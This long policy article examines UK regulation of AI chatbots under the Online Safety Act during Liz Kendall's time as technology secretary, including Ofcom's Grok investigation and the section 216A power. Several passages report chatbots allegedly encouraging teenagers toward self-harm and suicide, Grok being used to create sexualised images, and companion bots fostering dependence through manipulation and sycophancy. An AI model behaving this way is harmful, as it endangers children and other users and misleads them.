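# Liz Kendall on AI chatbots, children and gaps in the Online Safety Act

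## Which AI chatbots the Act covers, and what Kendall said about the rest

Liz Kendall, the Labour MP for Leicester West, was the United Kingdom's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology from 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026. Andy Burnham dismissed her when he became prime minister. He abolished her department (DSIT) the same day, and responsibility for online safety passed to the culture department, DCMS.

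Kendall's responsibilities included the Online Safety Act 2023 (the Act), which requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, enforces it. The Act has no category for AI chatbots, the programs that answer a user's messages in ordinary language. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot fits one of the definitions Parliament wrote for other kinds of service, and some chatbots fit none of them. Kendall told MPs in December 2025 that some chatbots were not covered and promised to close the gap.

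### The tests

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a short public guide of 18 December 2025, lists three kinds of service to which the rules apply:

- User-to-user services, which let people share images, videos, messages, comments or data with other people. Social media sites are the obvious example.
- Search services, which let people search more than one website or database.
- Services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot.

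The Act covers a chatbot that meets any of these definitions or forms part of a service that does. Ofcom describes a chatbot outside the Act as one that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases when it replies, and cannot generate pornographic content. Coverage does not depend on how lifelike the chatbot is or how many children use it. Ofcom also said that it could act only on harms within the Act, and that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament.

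### Four chatbots and one reply

If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself and it encourages her, the company's legal duties depend on which product she is using.

Ofcom counts a chatbot as a search service if it searches the live web before it answers. Under the illegal content duties, the company must then assess and reduce the risk that users meet criminal content, such as child sexual abuse material. If children are likely to use the service, the children's safety duties also require the company to protect under-18s from content that is legal but harmful to them. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister under Kendall, confirmed in a written answer of 8 December 2025 that both sets of duties apply. The answer is republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The chatbot must search more than one site,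 so a shop's help assistant that searches only the shop's own pages does not count as a search service.

An app that lets people publish characters they design for others to talk to, or post their chats for others to read, is a user-to-user service, and the company that runs it has the same two sets of duties. Ofcom treats AI-generated content that users share there the same way as human-made content.

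The provider of a chatbot that generates pornographic images must keep children out with highly effective age assurance, meaning a reliable check on whether a user is an adult. But if the chatbot neither searches the web nor connects its users with each other, the illegal content duties and children's safety duties do not apply, so the provider would not have to assess what the chatbot might tell users about self-harm. Ofcom's definition of pornographic content mentions images, video and audio but not text, so the age assurance requirement does not seem to cover an app that only writes sexual messages.

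The remaining product is a private companion app, where one user talks to one artificial friend. It has no web search, sharing or pornography, so none of the definitions fits it, and its maker owes no duty under the Act for the same reply. The law firm CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) names Replika as a possible example. Replika's users talk to an AI companion but not to one another.

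The government now describes the problem in much the same way. In its press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (8 December 2026), DCMS uses the term "standalone chatbot" for one that writes its own replies, has no live web search and gives users no way to pass those replies on to each other. DCMS accepts that two chatbots posing a similar risk can carry different protections. The tests also mean that a company can move its product into or out of the Act's scope by adding or removing a search function or a share button, without changing the conversations themselves.

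Adding to the list of crimes does not help with this. Narayan told the Commons in November 2025 that Kendall's team had made self-harm a priority offence, one of the crimes that services must take active steps against. That meant more work for a search chatbot but changed nothing for the companion app, because the duties apply only to services within the Act and the app was not one.

### What Kendall said, November 2025 to January 2026

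On 12 November 2025, Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told the House that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI, which produces new text and images (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). Her committee had wanted legislation to put generative AI in the same category as other high-risk services, but the government had refused. She asked when the Act covered a chatbot's advice, and whether it would be enforced.

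Narayan, answering for the government, said that the Act covered chatbots with live search or user-to-user engagement, and that Kendall had commissioned work on the Act's scope. He promised to report the findings to the House.

According to Westminster Brief's record of the session, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson said a moment later that Ofcom included only user-to-user and search services, leaving out one-to-one conversations, where some of the most acute harms occur. Narayan did not dispute this description and agreed to work with Ofcom on the question. The gap was therefore already known, and Kendall's review was probably useful because it committed ministers to a single reading of the Act.

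Kendall took up the subject herself in an interview that the Guardian published on 20 November, and announced the result of the review to Onwurah's committee on 3 December. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that she raised chatbots unprompted, after committee member Emily Darlington asked about the transparency of social media algorithms (Q55). Kendall said she had told officials to find out whether all AI chatbots were covered by the Act, and that her understanding from their work was "that they are not". She said she would now look at how to cover the rest, by legislation if necessary. She would also ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of the chatbots already in scope, and hold an event on AI and children's safety with the children's charity NSPCC in the new year.

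A few minutes later Dr Lauren Sullivan asked whether another Online Safety Act would be needed (Q60). Kendall was reluctant, saying that the existing Act would not be fully in force until autumn 2027 and that she wanted to see it used first. She made an exception for chatbots, where she "will act to fill those gaps". When Onwurah pressed her at the end of the session for a yes or no on an AI Bill (Q81), Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing Bill". Parliament took that narrower approach in 2026 when it added the section 216A power, which lets ministers extend the Act to illegal AI-generated content.

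Kendall did not say how large the gap was, and her department may not have known. On the day of the hearing, an MP asked in a written question what information DSIT held on the proportion of chatbots in the UK that use search. Narayan replied on 8 December, restating which chatbots the Act covered but giving no proportion.

Kendall gave her most exact account on 20 January 2026, during Commons exchanges on children's use of phones and social media. Stella Creasy, a Labour MP, asked what Ofcom could already do about AI chatbots. Kendall replied that the Act covered chatbots that used live search or shared user-to-user content, but not those that dealt with an individual "without live search or user-to-user content" (Parallel Parliament, *Mobile Phones and Social Media*, 2026). This agrees with Ofcom's guide from the previous month, except that she left out the pornography test. In December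 she had spoken of her "understanding" from officials' work, but she now dropped that hedge. She was, if anything, more guarded than before about the remedy. She said she was "considering" how to fill the gaps and would take further action if needed, but gave no date or legal route.

### The risks she named, and those that reporters added

In the statements cited here, Kendall described the danger of chatbots in general terms, without specifying an injury. She told the committee that she was "especially worried" about chatbots. In an answer about smartphones (Q62) she said chatbots and sleep both worried her, and she announced a campaign in Yorkshire and the Midlands to get parents talking to their children about online risks, including chatbots. That week she also urged Ofcom to protect children from "the dangers of AI chatbots" (UKTN, *Tech Secretary demands action to protect children from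 AI chatbots*, 2025).

Other people gave the specific examples. In the Commons on 12 November, an MP said that chatbots were prompting young people to suicide and self-harm, and Narayan, not Kendall, replied that each case was a deep tragedy. The Guardian reported its interview with Kendall alongside lawsuits in the United States over the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots. Coverage of the December hearing mentioned the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American whose mother linked his suicide to his relationship with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. These cases explain why the subject was in the news, but the claims in the lawsuits are allegations, and Kendall did not cite any of the cases in the committee's exchange on online safety.

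Setzer's case is also a poor illustration of the gap she was describing. He used Character.AI, a service where people publish chatbot characters for others to talk to. Resultsense (2025), a business website that summarised the Financial Times's report of the hearing, noted that Ofcom already claimed powers over user-made chatbots on user-to-user services. A British child on such a service would be using a product the Act covers. Whether the Act would have protected that child depends on enforcement, which new legislation on scope would not settle.

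Resultsense also reported that Kendall feared children would form "unhealthy relationships" with chatbots, and CMS repeated the phrase two weeks later. Both put quotation marks around "especially worried" but not around the part about relationships. In the transcript of her answers on online safety, Kendall says she is especially worried about AI chatbots, then moves straight on to the gaps and to legislation without mentioning relationships. The longer quotation in Resultsense doesn't mention them either, so the phrase is probably a reporter's interpretation.

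It may have been a fair guess at what her department thought. Shortly before DSIT opened its 2026 consultation on children's online safety, LBC reported that the consultation would probably examine risks including "emotionally dependent relationships" with chatbots. A DSIT spokesperson said that more and more young people were using chatbots as companions.

### How the worry stands up against the evidence

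Ofcom published the most useful figures on 24 November 2026, four months after Kendall left office. For the research behind its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), it had surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, together with their parents, in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article from the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, gives the main results. Among the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Children could give more than one reason.

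The news site bdnews24 (2026) adds further figures in a Bengali report on the survey. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and 82% at least weekly. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one, which included asking it to behave like a person. In a parallel survey of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 64% had recently used a chatbot. (The trade publication behind Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the age range for the 81% as 11 to 17. The other two reports both have 8 to 17.)

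The scale of use gave Kendall good reason to pay attention. Far fewer children used chatbots for companionship, at 9% of chatbot users, or about 7% of all children online. That is still a great many children, but most of the use Ofcom measured was for homework and curiosity. The 9% may also understate emotional use, since a child who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend may not think of that as company. Ofcom measured what children reported doing, which, as Children of the Digital Age points out, does not establish whether chatbots harmed them. The figures also do not separate standalone chatbots from those with live search, so they cannot show how many children used chatbots that the Act does not cover.

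Other surveys give more detail on the children most likely to be at risk. In *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 teenagers aged 13 to 18 in November 2025 and found that most thought AI companions understand. All of them already used companions, so the result does not describe British teenagers in general. In *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, Sandle (2026) reports research in which nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had used a chatbot for help with their mental health. The share was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, who mostly used chatbots alongside other help. This is more consistent with concern about a minority of children than about the whole age group.

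The charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents, and concluded that the government should place strong age-assurance requirements on AI chatbot providers, whether or not their chatbots meet the search or sharing tests. The aim is for providers to enforce their own minimum ages and give children a version suited to them. Under the Act as it stood in Kendall's time, a companion app with no pornography had no such obligation.

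Widening the Act's scope may not address the risk of dependence on chatbots. The illegal content duties and the children's safety duties both apply to content, and a chatbot can foster dependence without producing any harmful messages. Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published alongside the survey, considers this kind of risk. According to Children of the Digital Age's account of the paper, the problem may lie more in how a conversation develops over time, as the chatbot remembers, adapts and reassures, than in any single reply. Researchers have yet to establish how often this happens to children or how it affects them.

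It is also unclear how much being covered by the Act achieves. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, raised this with witnesses on 3 November 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She cited an Ofcom report on the first nine months of the children's safety duties, which found that the amount of harmful content children encountered had not changed significantly. Nine months is a short period, and the finding concerns online content generally rather than chatbots. But a search chatbot already owes these same duties to the 14-year-old, while the companion app does not.

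## Her pressure on Ofcom, and the Grok case

New legislation on chatbots would take time, and Kendall wanted quicker results from the existing Act. She depended on Ofcom for those, but it does not take orders from ministers on enforcement. She spent much of her ten months in office urging it to move faster.

### What a minister can tell Ofcom to do

As technology secretary, Kendall could influence Ofcom's general direction. The Act let her issue a statement of strategic priorities, which Ofcom must take into account. On limited grounds, such as national security or public safety, she could also direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice, the document that tells companies how to meet their duties. She appointed Ofcom's chair. Her department also laid some of Ofcom's rules before Parliament. The government's *Communications Act 2003* report on ministers' functions records that DSIT laid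 regulations about fees on Ofcom's behalf in June 2025.

The Act did not let Kendall order an investigation of a particular company or decide its outcome. On those matters she could only ask Ofcom, though a minister's request carries weight. Dame Chi Onwurah, who worked at Ofcom for six years before entering Parliament, told Kendall at a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing on 8 July 2026 that the regulator's conduct was "heavily influenced by the political will of those in the Government".

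As an example, Kendall told the same hearing that she had asked Ofcom to bring forward its crisis protocols, which require platforms to set up dedicated crisis teams and communicate better with the police. After unrest in Belfast, she had also asked it to remind platforms of their existing duties. The protocols were before Parliament by the time she spoke. Work on them had begun under her predecessor, Peter Kyle, after the Southport riots of 2024, so her request probably affected only their timing.

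### The letters of autumn 2025

Kendall's first published complaint, *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (2025), was a letter of 27 October to Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes. She acknowledged that the illegal content and children's safety duties were in place, but was concerned about delays to the further duties on "categorised services", mainly the largest platforms. These duties include giving adults more control over what they see (user empowerment) and applying a platform's own terms of service consistently. She asked whether Ofcom could consult on some of them sooner, as it had already done for the duties on disclosing how a child who has died had used a service.

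After the attack on a Manchester synagogue on 2 October, Kendall also asked Ofcom for an urgent account of what it was doing about antisemitism online. She also asked it to look for ways to spare safe and responsible companies undue fees, because the government's priority was economic growth.

Ofcom replied on 4 November and published a new timetable on 12 November. Kendall wrote back the same day, expressing her "deep disappointment". She was pleased that Ofcom had returned to its original dates for the terms-of-service duties. But the user empowerment duties were still late, and she feared the delay would hold back work to protect women and girls from harmful content and users from antisemitism.

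Kendall did not mention chatbots in either letter, although 12 November was also the day Onwurah told the Commons about the conflicting evidence on generative AI. The quarrel with Ofcom began over the timetable for large platforms. Even if Ofcom had met every date she wanted, the Act would not have covered any more chatbots.

Kendall then complained publicly, warning that Ofcom could lose people's trust if it did not use its powers. Ofcom replied that the delays were beyond its control, which was at least partly true. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had sued the technology secretary over the government's rules for deciding which services owe the extra duties, and Kendall acknowledged in October that Ofcom was reconsidering its process after the judgment. She also told Onwurah's committee on 3 December that Parliament had set deadlines for the duties on illegal content and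 children but none for categorising services. Still, Ofcom had gone back to its original dates for one set of duties, so it must have had some control over the timetable.

The exchange expanded to include chatbots at that December hearing, when Kendall said she would ask Ofcom to set out what it expected of chatbots already covered by the Act. Ofcom published its guide to chatbots 15 days later. The guide dealt mainly with which products the Act covers, so it only partly met her request.

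### Can Ofcom demand to see an algorithm?

At the hearing, Kendall and Emily Darlington, a Labour member of the committee, also appeared to disagree about the powers Ofcom already had. Darlington wanted social media companies to open their recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, to academics and Ofcom. Kendall replied that Ofcom could already require information about anything that drives illegal content or content harmful to children, and that she would expect it to do so (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Q56).

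According to Darlington, Ofcom had said it would not demand access to an algorithm unless somebody first complained that the algorithm was feeding users harmful material. She called this a "vicious circle", because without access nobody could gather more than anecdotes to support a complaint. Kendall and her most senior official, Emran Mian, both maintained that Ofcom had the power to demand access, and Kendall said she had received "quite clear advice" on it.

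Kit Malthouse, a Conservative member, suggested testing the point by sending Ofcom a complaint. Onwurah agreed, and said the committee would tell Ofcom that Kendall believed it had access to the algorithms. Kendall offered to send a complaint herself.

Ofcom had no witness in the room, so only Darlington described its position. Kendall was right that the power exists. Section 100 of the Act lets Ofcom demand the information it needs for its online safety work, and even remotely watch a company's algorithms operate. But Darlington's objection was that Ofcom did not use this power until it had a case, and Kendall could not settle that by citing the law. She also did not say whether academics should have access, which was half of the original question.

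### What happened with Grok

A month later Ofcom had a case that was more than anecdotal. It involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok began as a general assistant, and Musk's social network X then built a version into its platform, as the law firm CMS explains in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In late 2025 reports emerged that people were using Grok to "undress" photographs of women and children. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a "deluge" of such images on X.

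Kendall demanded that X deal with the images urgently. She said she expected to hear Ofcom's next steps within days, and that the government would support Ofcom if it sought to block the service in Britain. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom acted quickly, but the publicity and the nature of the images would have pushed it to do so even without her.

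X first responded by warning its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement by X's Safety account, to which the company referred the BBC, that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The statement did not address Ofcom's question of whether X itself had assessed and reduced the risk. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed the change in an update to *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) but kept the investigation open.

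Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor. This is a weak objection to the investigation, because possessing sexual images of children and sharing anyone's intimate images without their consent were already crimes, including when the images were AI-generated. The objection is stronger against blocking the whole of X, which would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom said in February that blocking would be a significant intervention with a high legal bar, and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

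### Why Ofcom investigated X but not the Grok app

Other users can see the images that the Grok account posts on X. X is a user-to-user service, so the illegal content duties apply to those images, and X must remove illegal ones quickly once it knows about them. But someone could open the separate Grok service and make the same image in a private conversation.

On 3 February, Ofcom said in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that, because of the way the Act treats chatbots, it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service". It could only consider whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography, which would not stop adults making illegal images. It was also still demanding answers from xAI about the risks.

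Three days later it became a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Anyone who used the standalone service to do this could now be prosecuted, but the Act still did not require xAI to prevent it.

In December Kendall had presented the gap as a problem of children and chatbots. Grok was a more concrete example, involving adult victims as well as children, and it led to the 2026 change in the law that gave ministers the section 216A power. Before that change, on 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI, covering how the companies had developed and used Grok. It could examine whether they had processed personal data lawfully, wherever the images appeared.

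### Where the investigation stands

Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information in the week after it opened the case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, it also planned for researchers to test X and its built-in Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom therefore had ways to examine a platform once it had opened a case, but Darlington's complaint had been about what it did before that point.

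In the latest development, on 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), explains that Ofcom had found a fault in X's protections for children that, in certain circumstances, let accounts reach pornography behind age gates without proof that their owners were adults. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped the children's safety part of the case, without making a finding on it, to concentrate on whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content.

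The case remained open. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would tell X what Ofcom believed it had done wrong and let it respond. Ofcom promised a further update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing failure, it can ask a court to cut off payments or advertising, or to block access in the UK.

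Nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had obtained changes from X but had not reached a decision on the images that prompted it. Ofcom had warned in February that such cases typically take months, because a company must have a full opportunity to respond and the decision must withstand a challenge. The Act's largest penalties were available, but Kendall had no way to speed up their use.

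### Too timid, or short of powers?

Some of the strongest criticism of Ofcom came from Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing material about suicide and self-harm online. He said he had lost confidence in Ofcom's leaders. The Molly Rose Foundation, the charity set up in her memory, accused the regulator of being timid. Ofcom's point about delays beyond its control only partly answers this. Court cases can explain why some duties came late, but the charity also thought Ofcom was too timid in using the duties already in force.

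Ofcom's broader defence is that formal investigations are a poor measure of its work. On 28 August 2026 it reported that several sites dedicated to content harmful to children had blocked British visitors or introduced age checks after its compliance teams approached them, without a formal investigation. These results are real, but they came from specialist sites. Ofcom also found that children's overall exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly, which suggests that the effect on the services most children use was still small.

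Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in June 2026, defended its pace before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October. He said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes and could not measure or punish a company's conduct until they existed. Meta had also sued Ofcom three times, and that week the regulator's head of legal was one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. Cheshire acknowledged that Ofcom was perceived as slow and legalistic, and said that changing this would depend partly on communication but ultimately on performance.

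Some of the difficulty lies in the law. Oliver Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, described the limits in a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom can start seeking a court order to block a site only while the site is breaking the rules. If the operator blocks British users, Ofcom loses that option, even though the operator could easily let them back in. Ofcom also cannot get a blocking order just because a company refuses to pay a fine, which is a problem with overseas companies that have no assets in the UK. Griffiths suggested changing both rules, and proposed that the committee consider a new power for Ofcom to require urgent action while a case is in progress.

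That last power would have been useful in January, when Kendall wanted action on Grok within days, but it would not have helped with the delayed duties on large platforms or any reluctance by Ofcom to use the powers it already had.

### The review of July 2026

When the government confirmed Cheshire's appointment on 3 June, Kendall said that the Act must be enforced "robustly and without compromise", as Roseveare (2026) reported in *Cheshire confirmed as Ofcom chair*. Cheshire promised to work constructively with the government while upholding Ofcom's operational independence. Less than two weeks later, in her *June progress statement* (2026), Kendall told him and Dawes about the planned social media ban for under-16s, which would add considerably to Ofcom's work. Dawes welcomed her commitment to provide extra money for it.

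Kendall met Cheshire on 7 July and told Onwurah's committee the next day that she had asked him for an "urgent review" of Ofcom's capabilities, experience, skills, priorities and focus (Q47). She wanted to know whether what Ofcom had in place was fit for purpose, and expected the results in the autumn. (Earlier in the transcript, at Q40, the new chair appears as "Ian Chapman", the name of the head of the research funding body UKRI. The exchange at Q60 makes clear that she meant Cheshire.)

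Cheshire (2026) instead presented the review as Ofcom's own when he wrote to Kendall on 15 July. He said Ofcom was "already undertaking a wide-ranging review" and that he and Dawes would receive its conclusions in the early autumn. He would then discuss them with ministers, especially any that needed government support or new legislation. It is unclear whether the review began with Kendall's request or was already under way when she made it.

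The review was to consider how Ofcom organised its online safety work, whether it had the right people, and how it divided its effort between writing policy and enforcing it. Cheshire agreed with part of Kendall's criticism, writing that he and Dawes believed Ofcom could be "faster, more agile and more outcome-focused". But he also included a question for ministers about whether Ofcom's own powers needed improvement.

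Kendall lost her job five days after he wrote. On 20 October Cheshire told the culture committee that Ofcom was "literally just finishing" the review, and that he would probably need to discuss it with the secretary of state before giving the committee the details. Ofcom does not appear to have published the conclusions.

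## The power to bring more chatbots under the Act

Ofcom could not act against most standalone chatbots until the law changed. On 15 February 2026, the day before a speech on online safety by the prime minister, Keir Starmer, the government promised to change it. In the UK government's press release *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), ministers promised to close a loophole and "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties". Kendall added that "we will tighten the rules on AI chatbots".

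According to the notes at the end of the release, the government would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, then before the House of Lords, to "allow the government to require" chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content. The headline described a duty on companies, but the amendment would only let a minister create that duty later.

Child-safety groups welcomed the announcement and asked for more. Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the NSPCC, wanted AI tools, platforms and devices to stop harmful content at its source. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation expected action on high-risk chatbots within months, but called the package a "downpayment" and asked Starmer for a new Online Safety Act. In December, Kendall had been reluctant to go as far as a new Act, and amending a Bill already in Parliament was much quicker than passing one.

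The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), dated 2 March, gives the reasons for taking a power. Chatbots work differently from search engines and social media, so the government wanted duties tailored to them, and it would not know which duties worked until it had consulted. A power would let it act without waiting for another suitable Bill. This is a good argument for leaving the details until later, but a weaker one for delaying the basic duty, because the Bill could have applied the existing illegal content duties to standalone chatbots from a fixed date and let ministers adjust them afterwards.

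### What section 216A lets ministers do

The power is in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It came into force on 29 April 2026, the day the Bill became law.

Section 216A applies to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service does so. The service need not search the web or let users share what it produces. The power therefore extends to the private companion app and the standalone Grok service, as well as image generators and many other products that are not chatbots.

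Ministers may use the power to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second risk could include a chatbot helping someone plan a terrorist attack, even if none of its replies would be illegal on its own.

For these purposes ministers can make regulations that amend or repeal any provision of the Online Safety Act except section 234, which defines "harm". Among other things, the regulations can:

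- apply the illegal content duties to AI services, or create similar duties for them;
- make providers report AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deal with fraudulent advertisements and pay fees to Ofcom;
- give Ofcom the power to demand information from providers, investigate them and fine them;
- rewrite the Act's definitions to bring AI services in or take them out;
- exempt some kinds of AI service, or set different rules for different kinds.

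The regulations can be stricter for AI services than the Act is for social media. Some existing duties cover only content linked to priority offences, but ministers may extend the equivalent duty for AI services to all illegal AI-generated content. Ministers may also regulate services based abroad if, according to the memorandum, the services can be used in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe they pose a material risk of significant harm to people there.

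Ministers do not have to make any regulations under section 216A. The only obligation is in section 249 of the 2026 Act, which requires the government to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on its progress towards making regulations, unless it has put a draft before Parliament by then.

### How Parliament votes on the regulations

Regulations under section 216A follow the affirmative procedure. A minister lays a draft before Parliament, and it becomes law only if the Commons and the Lords both vote for it. They can reject the draft but cannot amend it, whereas they can change a Bill line by line.

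Lawyers call a power to alter an Act by regulations a "Henry VIII" power, and the government's memorandum uses the term. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* highlighted how much of the Act ministers could change. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reported that critics warned this power and a second one in a Bill on children's wellbeing would weaken democratic scrutiny and give ministers too much authority.

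The government replied in the memorandum that it could use the power only for the stated purposes, and that the new duties would resemble those already in the Act. The stated purposes do limit the power, but the assurance about duties is less reassuring because section 216A permits duties like the existing ones and does not restrict ministers to them.

### The offence the Lords preferred

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, wanted to put the rules for chatbots directly into the Bill and back them with criminal penalties. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, the list of motions for a later Lords debate, contains the text of her amendments. They would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced illegal content or, in conversation with someone under 18, content harmful to children. A provider that failed to assess or manage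 the risks would also have committed an offence. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison, and directors who consented to the offence could have been prosecuted personally.

For under-18s, the prohibited content included a chatbot imitating a human in a way likely to mislead a child, and designs that coercively prolonged a conversation. Makers of companion chatbots would have had to assess the risks of addictive design, emotional manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), set limits on emotional intimacy, and encourage users to spend time with other people. A company could have defended itself by proving it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report bad content.

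In the debate of 18 March, Kidron objected that the government's power did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal harms (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She said officials had told her that they meant to narrow its scope later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She argued that a family whose child was in trouble would still have nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom has no duty to take up individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person they can pursue. She said 45 expert organisations supported her amendments.

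She also said that the government's amendment did not cover enforcement, but the enacted text lets ministers give Ofcom its full range of enforcement powers over AI services. Her point about families is stronger, because although ministers could make companies run complaints procedures, section 216A does not mention any right to take a company to court. One of Kidron's amendments would have let a person facing serious harm from a chatbot ask a court to order the provider to act.

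That day the Lords backed the government's power by 83 votes to 64 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026) and also voted for the offence (Figueiredo, *Creation of criminal offense for unsafe AI chatbots gets UK lawmakers' backing*, 2026). The two approaches could have worked together, with Ofcom regulating most services and prosecutors taking the worst cases, although Kidron had described the choice as binary.

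### Why the offence did not become law

The Commons considered the amendments on 14 April. Replying to Onwurah and others, Sarah Jones, the policing minister, argued that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law and would reach companies overseas (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). She also said that Kidron's amendments would miss AI image generators and talking toys such as Gabbo.

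Jones had a point about image generators, because Kidron's definition covered only systems designed to mimic a human or hold human-like conversations. But Jones's point about toys is hard to accept, since a toy that chats with a child seems to fit that definition.

The drafting had a worse problem. One line required a companion chatbot's risk assessment to ensure that the chatbot used language suggesting its relationship with the user should exclude other people. Kidron presumably meant the opposite. She had offered to improve the text with the government, but a mistake like this is more serious in a law that carries prison sentences.

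Some MPs wanted the government to do more than deal with illegal output. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative, called for a safety-by-design approach that would stop harmful AI products from reaching the market (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Onwurah accepted that the government would reject the offence, but complained that enforcement was slow or non-existent even for chatbots already under the Act. She asked for action before the end of the year. Jones promised to work with Kendall's department to do what they could as quickly as possible.

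The Commons rejected Kidron's amendments and offered the progress report in their place. When the Bill returned to the Lords on 16 April, Kidron called the offer "process not action" and asked peers to insist on the offence. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that both sides wanted to protect children and disagreed only about which method would be most effective and enforceable. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The Bill went back and forth between the Houses several more times before it became law.

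Two law firms' accounts of the offence seem to conflict. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the position after the Lords had approved the offence and before the Commons had considered it, and correctly treats it as a proposal. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists it among the changes the Act made, which appears to be wrong. The Commons offered the progress report as a replacement for the offence, and that replacement is now section 249, with the same wording, so the Lords must have accepted it.

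The Act contains narrower offences that may have caused some of the confusion. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) explains that they target AI tools for generating intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and apply to companies as well as individuals. They do not make it a crime to supply a chatbot that encourages self-harm or manipulates a child.

RPC told companies they faced no immediate risk, but suggested they check their models' training data and stress-test their safeguards. That was sensible advice even without the offence, because ministers could still impose duties under section 216A. Stephenson Harwood expected them to do so in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026).

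### Two claims Kendall made about the law

On 20 May 2026, three weeks after the Act passed, Kendall said she had already legally required chatbots to protect users from illegal content. Chatbots with live search or sharing already had this duty under the original 2023 Act. Her claim was wrong about the rest, which she had promised to deal with but which still had no such duty. The maker of a private companion app did not have to carry out a new risk assessment, and Ofcom could not fine it for failing to do one.

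A parent who heard her would reasonably have thought the protection was already in place. The government contradicted her in its own press release of 8 December, describing standalone chatbots as not covered and asking how best to use the power. She may have meant that the difficult part was over, since ministers no longer needed a new Bill.

In July Kendall called lawmaking too slow and warned against powers that escape scrutiny. Section 216A is subject to scrutiny because both Houses must approve the regulations, but they will have less control over the regulations than they had over the Bill. A peer who wants the rules to cover emotional manipulation can vote against the draft regulations but cannot add a clause, as Kidron tried to do with the Bill. The yearly debates on online safety that Kendall also talked about would let MPs question ministers regularly but not rewrite regulations.

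A Bill can also receive little scrutiny. The House of Commons Library (2026) counted 532 Lords amendments to this Bill, and on 16 April Kidron's supporters gave up their speeches to save time.

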